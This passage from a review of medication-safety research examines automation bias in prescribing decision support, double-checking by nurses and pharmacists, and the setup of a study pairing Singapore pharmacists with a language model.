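The 41% threshold is only a guide, partly because it ignores false corrections. If a wrongly withheld medicine counts as much as a missed error, and the system's failures come in the same pairs as in the experiment, the threshold rises to about 67%. If a withheld medicine counts half as much, the threshold is about 58%. The right weight depends on the medicine, since withholding an anticoagulant after a clot may be as dangerous as many of the planted errors.

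People's vigilance also depends on how reliable they find the system. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation led to more automation bias, so users of a very good system may catch even fewer of its rare failures than these students did. Even if clinicians caught no unflagged errors, a system that flagged more than 56% of errors would still reduce misses, provided that clinicians acted on correct alerts as often as the students did. In that extreme case, however, clinicians' review would add nothing to the software's error detection.

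That proviso may not hold in practice. All of the correct alerts in the experiment warned of a serious danger, but hospital systems also produce many alerts that do not matter. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a 2006 review in which prescribers overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. These rates include sensible overrides of irrelevant warnings, so they are not miss rates. But if habit led clinicians to override half of the important alerts too, no value of *q* would bring misses below the students' unaided rate.

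Human factors researchers use a different rule of thumb, that imperfect automation is better than none if it is more than 70% reliable. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites this threshold, and *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites roughly the same figure. Reliability here covers all of a system's advice, including its advice on correct items, while *q* covers only the errors present. The two thresholds therefore can't be compared directly, and neither replaces measuring the unaided rate for the task in question.

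Evidence from hospitals is more favourable to alerts than the wrong-alert condition might suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, cites an earlier review that found fewer prescribing errors in hospitals using electronic ordering with decision support. The formula would predict this for systems that flag a good share of the errors, although electronic ordering also prevents some errors without an alert.

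### Less checking when alerts were present

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used the computer logs from the same experiment to find out which students had opened the drug reference. It left out the interrupted scenarios, because the interruption came while students were using the reference, and this left 240 scenarios in each condition. The researchers had checked beforehand that the reference contained enough information to identify the errors.

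| | No support | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Miss rate among those who opened it | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Miss rate among those who did not | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

Even with no alerts and a direct suggestion to use the reference, fewer than half of the students looked up the medicine that mattered. With wrong alerts, fewer than one in six did, although 48.9% opened the entry for the safe medicine that the software had flagged. The alert seems to have directed their checking to the wrong drug. Of those who read the entry for the flagged medicine, 45.9% still withheld it, even though the entry contradicted the alert.

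More than a third of the unaided students who opened the right page still missed the error, a kind of failure psychologists call "looking but not seeing". This limits what a hospital can learn from an audit trail showing that a reviewer opened the right page.

Students with wrong alerts missed 77% of the errors, compared with 47% for unaided students in these scenarios. Only about a quarter of this increase is associated with opening the right entry less often. If students with wrong alerts had opened it only 15.4% of the time but had otherwise done as well as unaided students, they would have missed about 54% of the errors. The rest of the increase arose because they missed more errors whether or not they opened the entry, perhaps because they read it less carefully and thought less about the patient's history. An earlier analysis of the experiment, summarised in the 2019 paper, fits this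 explanation, as it found that students who missed errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them.

The researchers consider it very likely that reduced checking caused errors, but the study's design supports only part of that claim. They assigned the alerts randomly, so the alerts caused the change in look-ups. But students chose what to look up, and a student who already suspects a medicine is more likely to open its entry. Some of the link between looking up medicines and catching errors may therefore exist because suspicion prompted the look-up, or because careful students did more of both. Thirty-four of the 120 students opened at least one entry in every scenario, and eleven never opened any.

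Students also spent less of their task time in the reference when they had alerts. The estimated share was 34% with no support, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. It was slightly lower for students who missed errors (24.7%) than for those who did not (28.4%). These estimates cover 366 of the 720 scenarios, excluding those in which nobody opened the reference and others with missing or extreme timings.

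Students' time in the reference fell most when the alerts were correct, and they also missed the fewest errors in that condition. Checking less is part of the benefit of good software and is dangerous only when the software is wrong. But students, like any reviewers, can't tell whether it is wrong until someone checks.

Decision support does not always reduce checking. Tsai and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 30 American pharmacists who compared photographs of dispensed pills with reference images, with and without AI advice. They looked at the photograph about 4.4 times per task without AI, 4.3 times with simple AI advice, and 5.1 times when the display also showed how uncertain the AI was. When the advice was wrong, they spent longer on the photograph, a median of 1.3 seconds compared with 0.8.

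The pharmacists could check the evidence at a glance on their screen, while the students had to open a separate page and read it. This may be why the students checked less and the pharmacists did not. But Tsai and colleagues report that wrong advice in the simple version still lowered the pharmacists' accuracy, so reviewers can be misled even when they keep checking the evidence.

### The missing effect of complexity and interruptions

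Lyell and colleagues expected complex scenarios and interruptions to make automation bias worse, and found no significant effect of either on it.

| Type of scenario | Miss rate, no support | Miss rate, correct alerts | Miss rate, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |

The complex scenarios had almost three times as much information and students found them more demanding, yet they caught a similar share of the errors in both types. The 2019 analysis makes this more puzzling, because students with eight medicines to check spent about as long in the reference as students with three. They spent 33.6% of their time there in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones, which comes to roughly a minute in both cases when multiplied by the median task times.

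Lyell and colleagues suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been hard enough to produce the full effect, or that the difficulty levels may have been too close together for a difference to emerge. After an interruption, half-finished orders on the screen reminded students where they had stopped, and nothing else competed for their attention. A doctor called away to another patient has less help resuming the task.

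The study was also too small to rule out moderate effects, since the researchers chose a sample of 120 to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more. Among students with no support, those who were interrupted missed nine percentage points more errors than those who were not. A difference of that size would matter on a ward, but this experiment could easily have missed it. The one significant effect of complexity was that unaided students wrongly withheld the designated safe medicine more often in complex scenarios (12.5%) than in simple ones (3.3%). A longer list of medicines and symptoms gives students more apparent reasons to distrust a good order.

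### Students in a simulation

The prescriptions were not for real patients, so students may have checked less than they would on a ward, despite instructions to treat the cases as real. But they also worked without time limits, ringing phones or a queue of other patients, all of which could make a working doctor miss more errors. It is unknown whether, overall, these differences made students miss more or fewer errors than they would in practice.

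Every scenario also contained a dangerous error, so errors were far more common than on a ward. People may look for errors differently when they are rare. The experiment cannot show how students would have behaved after months with a system that was nearly always right.

In every scenario, the wrong-alert condition both omitted the correct alert and showed a false one. A student who saw a warning about one medicine may have decided that the software had found the problem and stopped looking. If so, the 77.8% miss rate overstates how often students would miss an error when the system fails to flag it but shows no false alert. The 2019 paper acknowledges that its design can't fully separate the two effects. Separating them would take at least one more condition, with a missing alert and no false one.

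The most obvious limit of the 49.1% baseline is that it comes from inexperienced students, and qualified doctors may well miss fewer errors. If doctors missed 25% of errors unaided and otherwise responded to alerts as the students did, a system would have to flag about 76% of the errors before it reduced the number they missed, compared with 41% for the students.

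## General practitioners and junior doctors before and after advice

In two experiments, qualified doctors working unaided did about as poorly as the students, who had caught about half of the planted errors. General practitioners (GPs) prescribed correctly in 50.4% of simulated cases before they saw any advice, and junior hospital doctors did so in 48.2% of tasks with no alert. However, these figures don't show that doctors prescribe no better than students, because the tasks differed and researchers choose how hard the cases in such experiments are.

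### GPs who answered before seeing advice

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, describes the GP experiment, which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt also published as a journal article in 2014. Twenty-six NHS GPs each completed 20 scenarios on a website, for a total of 520 cases. Each scenario described a patient in a paragraph or two and gave a diagnosis that the GP could assume was correct. The GP typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it on a six-point scale. A simulated decision support system then recommended a treatment, and the GP could keep the original prescription or type a new one.

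Each GP received correct advice in 14 scenarios and wrong advice in the other six, which the software selected at random. One scenario described a young man with an infected bursa, a fluid-filled cushion at the elbow. The right answer was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a suitable painkiller. The wrong advice was an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, which would have left the infection untreated.

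The GPs were therefore writing prescriptions, while the students were mostly checking a list that someone else had written. The GPs also had no drug reference on the screen, and some people who tested the website beforehand said they wanted to consult one.

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before advice** | 235 (45.2%) | 27 (5.2%) |
| **Wrong before advice** | 68 (13.1%) | 190 (36.5%) |

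The GPs' prescribing accuracy rose from 50.4% before advice to 58.3% after it. They switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one harmful switch.

The 5.2% figure understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because it is a share of all 520 cases and only 156 of them came with wrong advice. In about half of those 156, the GP's first answer was probably wrong already. GPs therefore had roughly 79 right answers to lose, and they gave up 27 of them, or about a third. By the same reasoning, GPs received correct advice on about 181 cases they had first answered wrongly, and they corrected 68 of them, or 38%. They gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, which fits Goddard's finding that they could not reliably tell good advice from bad.

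A GP who had copied every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time. With advice, the GPs did better than they had alone but worse than the system would have alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same order in their reviews. If the GPs had responded the same way to a system that was always right, they would have been right only about 69% of the time, because they kept most of their wrong answers. On the same assumption, the advice would do more good than harm only if it were right more than about 48% of the time.

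### How Goddard scored the answers

GPs answered in their own words, so Goddard compared their prescriptions with British prescribing guidance and asked three clinical experts to score a random sample of 20 cases. The experts agreed 85% of the time. This level of agreement is reasonable for prescribing, where several drugs may be acceptable, but it leaves some doubt about a baseline so close to one half.

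The rule for scoring incomplete answers probably affected the switching rates too. Some GPs first named the right drug but left out the dose. Goddard scored that first answer as wrong if the GP then adopted the correct dose from the advice, and as right if the GP adopted an incorrect one. The rule was meant to record which way the advice had moved the GP, but it made the "before" score depend partly on the GP's later answer, and it would have added to both helpful and harmful switches. The thesis does not report how many answers this affected.

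The sample is another weakness. Goddard aimed for 72 GPs, but only 119 of the about 3,000 who were emailed an invitation opened it. Because the response was so low, Goddard had to drop a planned test of time pressure. GPs who volunteer for an online study of prescribing software may also be more interested in such software than their colleagues are.

### What committing to an answer changes

In this design, each doctor answers the same scenario with and without advice. Lyell and colleagues' students also worked with and without alerts, but they saw each scenario only once. Lyell and colleagues could therefore compare totals between conditions, but could not tell whether a student who missed an error with a wrong alert would have caught it without one. Goddard could identify the 27 right answers that GPs abandoned, whereas a comparison of totals would have shown only the net gain of 41 right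 answers.

Goddard's review of earlier research includes four experiments that compared wrong advice with no advice. People made the wrong decision 54.1% of the time with wrong advice and 42.3% without advice. In four other studies, which recorded answers before and after advice, people switched from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases. Like the GPs' 5.2%, this range is a share of all cases, so the lower numbers don't necessarily mean the problem is much less worrying.

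The main drawback of asking clinicians for an answer before showing them advice is that they may defend it. Goddard cites research by Berner and colleagues in which physicians anchored strongly on the diagnoses they had made before using a decision support system. Teich and colleagues found physicians more receptive to advice that did not require them to change their plans. A GP who has already typed a prescription may therefore resist advice they would have accepted beforehand. This would reduce both helpful and harmful switches.

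Answering first also makes doctors think about the case before seeing the software's advice. Students who had alerts from the start spent less time checking the drug reference, and a doctor who has already written a prescription can't skip the work in the same way. For both reasons, the harmful-switch rate may underestimate how often wrong advice would lead to errors when an AI system drafts the prescription and a doctor approves it. No GPs in the experiment saw the advice first, so the size of any underestimate is unknown.

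Doctors can also improve an answer on a second attempt without any advice, because they have had longer to think. To limit this, Goddard prevented GPs from rereading the scenario once the advice appeared. But no group answered twice without advice in between, so second thoughts may account for some of the switches in either direction.

Ordinary GP software also often gives advice after the doctor has decided. Pulse's *GPs only act on 2% of computer prescribing alerts, says study* describes NHS research in which only 2% of alerts led to any action. The researchers suggested that GPs ignored the alerts partly because they appeared at the end of prescribing. Many may also have been irrelevant.

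### Experience, confidence and trust

The GPs had 2 to 40 years of clinical experience, with an average of 16. Goddard found no significant correlation between years of experience and the number of right answers, either before advice (0.23) or after it (−0.19). With 26 doctors, this is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. By a rough calculation, the true correlation before advice could be between about −0.2 and 0.6, so more experienced GPs could have been noticeably better without the study detecting it.

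Experience was much more clearly related to switching. More experienced GPs changed fewer answers, with a correlation of −0.61. They also seemed to make fewer harmful switches, though this difference was not statistically significant. Because the advice was right more often than the GPs were, a GP who rarely switched avoided some bad advice but also missed more of the good advice.

GPs were less confident in the answers they went on to change (3.76 out of 6 on average) than in those they kept (4.5). After changing an answer, they were about as confident when the change was harmful as when it was helpful. Their confidence in the final prescription would therefore have been little use for finding the cases where the advice had misled them.

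GPs' trust in this system predicted switching, but their trust in decision support in general did not. The 18 GPs who said they trusted the system made more switches than the eight who distrusted it. They gave this rating at the end, so following the advice may have led them to trust the system, as well as the other way round. Even the four GPs who described the advice as unreliable had each changed at least two answers after seeing it, and two of them had made harmful switches.

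GPs gave significantly more right answers, and felt more confident, in scenarios rated medium than in those rated hard. They switched answers somewhat more often in the hard scenarios, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The rate of harmful switches did not differ significantly, but this may only be because there were so few.

### Junior doctors with and without alerts

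In *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011), 24 junior doctors each did 30 simulated prescribing tasks in random order. In each task, the software showed no alert, an unobtrusive alert that did not interrupt the doctor's work, or an interrupting alert in a pop-up window.

| Type of alert | Odds of an error, compared with no alert | Approximate error rate |
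|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52% |
| Unobtrusive | 3.2 times lower | 25% |
| Interrupting | 11.6 times lower | 9% |

The 52% comes from Goddard's thesis, which gives the doctors' average accuracy without alerts as 48.2%. The other two error rates are estimates based on applying the published odds ratios to that figure. The confidence intervals are wide. For interrupting alerts, the odds ratio could be anywhere from 6.0 to 22.3, which corresponds to an error rate between about 5% and 15%.

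With interrupting alerts, doctors' error rate fell from 52% to 9%, about a sixth of its original level. With unobtrusive alerts, it roughly halved. Scott and colleagues write that doctors with interrupting alerts were 11.6 times less likely to make an error, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in risk when errors are common.

These results are close to the students', who missed 49% of errors without alerts and 8% with correct alerts that they had to answer. Junior doctors seem to have needed alerts, and benefited from them, about as much as the students did. But Scott and colleagues did not test wrong alerts, so their experiment can't show whether qualified doctors are better than students at resisting them.

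The advantage of interrupting alerts may also be smaller on a real ward, where doctors see far more of them. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and found that prescribers accepted advice least often when it came in pop-ups that interrupted them. Some of this apparent resistance comes from how studies measure acceptance, because a doctor may dismiss a pop-up and change the order later. Studies that checked patients' charts for such changes found acceptance rates about twice those in studies that counted clicks.

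Interruptions can also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing with alerts. In one study, however, an alert meant to stop doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic was very hard to override, and it delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

### Why the unaided figures are close to one half

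Goddard wanted scenarios hard enough for correct advice to make a visible difference, but not so hard that nobody could answer them. She kept 20 of 35 draft scenarios, partly on the basis of difficulty ratings by GPs and a pharmacist. She included no easy scenarios, because bad advice would have been obvious in them and might have made the GPs suspicious of the advice in the others. Goddard describes the resulting baseline of 50.4% as appropriate for the experiment, and did not intend it as an estimate of how often GPs prescribe correctly in their surgeries.

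The GPs in Goddard's experiment got 49.6% of their first answers wrong, compared with an error rate of 4.1% in the PRACtICe study. Part of the gap comes from Goddard's stricter scoring, and part comes from leaving out routine cases, which make up most of what GPs prescribe. If Goddard had added ten easy scenarios that GPs answered correctly 95% of the time, the share of correct first answers would have risen from 50% to about 65% with no change in the doctors' ability.

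None of these experiments gave the same cases to students and qualified doctors, so they can't show how much unaided prescribing improves with training. It probably improves somewhat, and consultants had a lower error rate than junior doctors on the wards in the EQUIP study. The experiments do show that qualified doctors working alone can get about half of a set of difficult prescriptions wrong. They give less reason to expect doctors to respond to software very differently from students. *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians’ Prescription*, a trial of two alert layouts, reports no significant link between medical experience, from student to expert physician, and the number of alerts people opened or rejected.

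The difficulty of the cases also affects whether advice helps, and a system that helped GPs with hard cases could make them less accurate on easy ones. Suppose GPs were right on 95% of easier cases before seeing advice, and the advice was still right 70% of the time. If they switched as readily as in Goddard's experiment, their accuracy would fall to about 87%, because they would change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The real fall would probably be smaller, since GPs switched less when they felt confident.

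## What a second human check adds

In the experiments with students, GPs and junior doctors, each person worked alone or with software. On a ward or in a pharmacy, a second person often checks the prescription or the dose before the patient takes it. Hospitals sometimes add this check after a serious error, assuming the second person will catch what the first one missed. That assumption holds only if the two people tend to miss different errors.

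Most research on second checks concerns nurses giving drugs, not clinicians reviewing prescriptions. A nurse checking a dose mainly compares it with the doctor's order, so two nurses can both do this perfectly and still give a drug the doctor should not have ordered. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, and treats finding an error in the prescription itself as a different task that requires critical thinking. Tests of pharmacists are closer to prescription review, but few are controlled experiments.

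### Errors that both reviewers miss

Suppose one reviewer misses a share *m₁* of the errors and another misses a share *m₂*. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer is no more likely to miss an error because the first one did, and:

*share that both miss = m₁ × m₂*

Two reviewers who each miss 49%, as the unaided students did, would then both miss 24%.

In practice, misses usually overlap. The correlation, *r*, measures by how much. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. To calculate it, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. A reviewer's average score is the miss rate, *m*, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The covariance of the two sets of scores is the share of errors that both miss, minus the share they would both miss if they were independent. Since *r* is the covariance divided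 by the two standard deviations:

*share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))*

| Miss rate of each reviewer | Both miss, *r* = 0 | Both miss, *r* = 0.25 | Both miss, *r* = 0.5 | Both miss, *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 24% | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% |

If two reviewers have the same miss rate, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses halves the number of extra errors the second one catches, compared with independent misses. When the reviewers are good, it also causes a large relative increase in the share of errors that both miss. If each misses 20%, that share triples from 4% to 12%.

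Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never meet, because some errors are harder for both of them to find. Suppose that half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 88%. Each reviewer then misses 49% of all errors. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss 1% of the easy errors and 77% of the hard ones, or 39% overall, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Choosing a second reviewer who finds different errors hard may therefore help more than keeping the reviewers apart.

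A second reviewer can also add false corrections. The unaided students wrongly withheld the designated safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios. If two such reviewers made independent mistakes and either could block an order, they would block about 14% of these safe medicines.

### Nurses checking each other's doses

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed the research on nurses' double checks in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 hospital studies, all about giving drugs, and rated only three as good quality. In one of these, from Finland, double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. Another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. No study measured harm to patients.

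Some of the weaker studies counted errors in ways that could mislead. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for errors in the single-checking group's records. That probably made double-checking look better than it was. The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on Australian wards for older patients and recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. It relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, its researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

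A later study at a children's hospital in Sydney instead used observers, who followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in 2016 and recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know whether a second nurse had checked the dose then compared the observations with the patients' charts. The hospital required an independent double check for most medicines, meaning the nurses were not to tell each other what they expected to find.

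| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without a complete double check | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of an error with a double check, compared with none (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Nurses double-checked more than 90% of the doses for which the policy required it, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning one nurse gave the second nurse information such as the drug's name or the calculated dose. The required checks had no significant association with errors. Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, perhaps because nurses asked for help when they were unsure. But nurses chose which doses to check, so other differences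 could also explain the result.

These findings don't rule out a benefit from the required checks. Only 231 of those doses lacked a complete double check, and the confidence interval includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Independent checks were too rare to assess. The study also could not show whether nurses catch prescribing errors. It defined an error as a departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so accurately giving a wrongly prescribed dose did not count as an error.

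*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested the independent checks that the Sydney nurses rarely did. Pairs of nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair did both single and independent double checking, in random order. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently found 77.7%. If the nurses' misses had been independent, and each nurse had checked as well as when alone, the pairs would have found about 89%. By the formula above, the shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between the nurses' misses, although part of the shortfall may be due to nurses making less effort when paired.

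Only experienced nurses benefited from checking in pairs, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant. If two people each check as carefully as they would alone, they should find at least as many errors as one person, unless one talks the other out of a correct suspicion. The less experienced nurses' lower rate in pairs may be due to chance, but the trial also found that these nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair.

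One experiment with nurses did include a prescribing error. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) asked 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to treat a simulated patient, and planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Every double-checking pair noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of single-checking pairs. Only 33% of double-checking pairs and 9% of single-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, which Pfeiffer classes as an error in the prescription. Fourteen of the 21 double-checking pairs therefore missed an unsafe order. The difference in noticing the wrong dose was not statistically significant, and the groups gave different drugs, insulin and midazolam, so nurses may simply have been more cautious with insulin.

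The better result for the wrong drug fits evidence from outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains. They were more accurate when matching information than when the task required critical analysis. Pairs who checked independently were also more accurate than pairs who checked together. Reviewing a prescription takes more analysis than matching a label, so studies of nurses matching doses to orders may overestimate what a second prescription reviewer would catch.

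### Shared mistakes and reduced effort

Koyama and colleagues distinguish errors that come from one person, such as a lapse of attention, from errors with an outside cause, such as illegible writing. A second person is unlikely to have the same lapse at the same moment, but may misread the same illegible writing. Similarly, if a record omits an allergy, every reviewer who relies on it can make the same mistake. Shared training or local habit can also lead reviewers to the same error, as on the orthopaedic ward in the EQUIP interviews where everyone prescribed the same dangerous combination.

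Seeing a colleague's answer also makes the second checker more likely to repeat the colleague's error, because people tend to look for confirmation of what they have just heard. A junior nurse may also hesitate to correct a senior one. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs were still present when nurses did the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step but did not recognise it as wrong.

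Hospital records usually can't distinguish a primed check from an independent one. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, points out that a recorded double check may only mean that one nurse agreed with another. A clinician who approves a drafted prescription is also doing a primed check, whether a colleague or an AI system wrote the draft, because they see the proposed answer from the start.

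People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people watched an automated system for failures, alone or in a team. Those who shared the job and expected no individual feedback did fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures, so the team did no better than one person working alone. When team members expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and the team found more failures than one person did.

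This behaviour has an economic explanation. Checking takes effort, and someone who skips it still benefits if a colleague catches the error. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of this free-riding. The incentive to skip checking may be strongest when the other checker seems very good. *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off* (Reynolds, 2023) reports that people also loaf when their co-worker is a robot.

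The effects of overlap and reduced effort add up. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 51% of errors working alone, but each catches a quarter fewer, about 38%, because the other is there. If their misses are independent, 38% of errors get past both reviewers, compared with 24% at full effort. If their misses instead have a correlation of 0.5, 50% get past both, which is no better than the 49% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

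### Pharmacists and dangerous pairs of drugs

In *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations*, Roe, Long and King (2016) report a Chicago Tribune test of 255 pharmacies in Illinois and three neighbouring states. Reporters brought in real prescriptions, written by a Chicago doctor, for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together. Two pharmacy professors helped to choose five pairs, three of them life-threatening, whose interactions they thought pharmacists should easily catch. One of the five was simvastatin and the antibiotic clarithromycin.

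A pharmacy passed if the pharmacist tried to contact the doctor about the interaction or warned the reporter. A printed leaflet in the bag did not count. Of the 255 pharmacies, 52% sold the drugs without a warning. Among the chains named, the failure rate ranged from 30% at Walgreens to 63% at CVS. About 30 shops were tested per chain, so each of those rates could be off by around 17 percentage points. According to Consumerist's *Pharmacists Will Hand Over Drug Combinations That Could Kill You* (2016), 23 of 32 independent pharmacies failed.

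This test concerns prescribing errors, because each pair of prescriptions contained a planted interaction, although the reporters recorded what happened at dispensing. But it does not show how many errors pharmacists miss without decision support, because most pharmacies had software that was designed to flag interactions and should have been able to flag these well-established ones. Roe and colleagues found that either such alerts did not work or pharmacists ignored them, and the 52% figure does not separate these causes. In NPR Illinois' *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016), Long blamed "flag fatigue", since the computers also raise flags about other matters, such as insurance.

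The figure also measures how often pharmacists failed to act, which may be more often than they failed to notice the interaction. A pharmacist who noticed it but said nothing, assuming the doctor had considered it, would have failed the test. Such deference is still a problem in a second check, but better alerts alone would not fix it. Time pressure may have contributed too. Pharmacists described hurrying to fill hundreds of prescriptions a day, and CVS tracked whether its pharmacies filled prescriptions in the promised time.

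An earlier test had found similar results. In 1996, U.S. News & World Report sent reporters to pharmacies in seven American cities, and well over half of the pharmacists failed to warn them about dangerous drug combinations, according to Picayune Item's *Don’t rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1*. CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017) reports that after the Chicago test, CVS, Walgreens and Wal-Mart promised changes that included training for 123,000 pharmacists and technicians, and the governor of Illinois proposed new rules. The proposals included a mystery-shopper programme, according to ProPublica's *The breakthrough uncovering danger at the pharmacy counter*. Regular mystery-shopper tests would let a regulator measure whether the training had worked.

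A more recent test in Saudi Arabia had worse results. Alhazmi, Alghuthmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management*, sent trained people on 134 unannounced visits to ask for two drugs that interact. The visitors had no prescription, so this study concerns dispensing, not the review of a doctor's decision. Pharmacists refused to sell the drugs without a prescription in 18 visits. They recognised the interaction in 20 of the other 116 visits (17%).

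Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main explanation. In a survey before the visits, 63% to 69% of pharmacists correctly described each of the four interactions. About half said they always checked for interactions before dispensing, but during the visits pharmacists consulted a reference only 5% of the time and spent less than a minute on review 59% of the time. The survey relied on volunteers, who may have been better informed than other pharmacists. Even so, a clinician's score on a knowledge test could be a poor guide to how many errors they will catch at work.

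Controlled experiments in which pharmacists look for planted prescribing errors seem rare. One in Singapore also paired pharmacists with a language model. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* gives a less direct comparison, from a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs. Pharmacists there rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. They judged 94 of 39,798 improper in the control group and 400 of 39,810 in a group with a more pharmacist-led process. If the two sets of prescriptions were similar and the pharmacists' judgements were right, the control group's check missed at least three-quarters of the problems. But nobody had planted errors in these prescriptions, so some of the extra findings could be false corrections.

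### The case for a second check

A second check can be worthwhile even if it is far from independent of the first. If a batch of 1,000 orders contains 80 errors, one reviewer who misses 49% of them would leave about 39. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would reduce that to about 29, provided neither reviewer became less careful. Ten fewer wrong orders could justify the cost if the errors were dangerous, but perhaps not if they were minor. At the Sydney hospital, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and the researchers estimated the cost at A$2.7 million a year.

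The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies to the review by Koyama and colleagues. The institute, an American nonprofit, agrees that good studies are scarce but still recommends independent double checks if hospitals use them selectively. This is reasonable for drugs with which a single mistake can kill, because such errors are so rare that even a large trial could fail to detect a benefit. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that preventing these errors may be an important function of double-checking.

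Some evidence from dispensing also favours a second check. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies in community pharmacies in which a double check found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, about half of them potentially significant. Like the counts from English wards, these figures leave out the errors that everyone missed.

A second reviewer with different information is more likely to find different errors. Ward pharmacists, for example, do this when they check what a patient was taking at home. Patients also have their own information, such as what their usual tablets look like. In *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, patients had detected 50% of 19,550 reported dispensing errors, and pharmacy staff 30%. Patients found many of these errors only after a pharmacy had given them the wrong medicine. They would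 be much less likely to notice that a doctor had prescribed the wrong one.

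## Pharmacists in Singapore with and without a language model

A language model can also act as a second reviewer, and it may miss different errors from the pharmacist it works with. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six pharmacists from two hospitals in Singapore. The researchers counted the planted prescribing errors found by the pharmacists alone, by the model alone, and by the pharmacists with the model's advice. Singaporean public bodies and a medical school funded the work, and the researchers declared no competing interests.

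### How the study worked

The researchers wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties and planted 91 errors in them. Each case had a clinical note and a prescription, typically with 13 medication orders. The patients had several illnesses, and 16 of the 40 had moderate to severe kidney disease, which changes the safe dose of many drugs. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm, 48 moderate harm, and 14 little or none.

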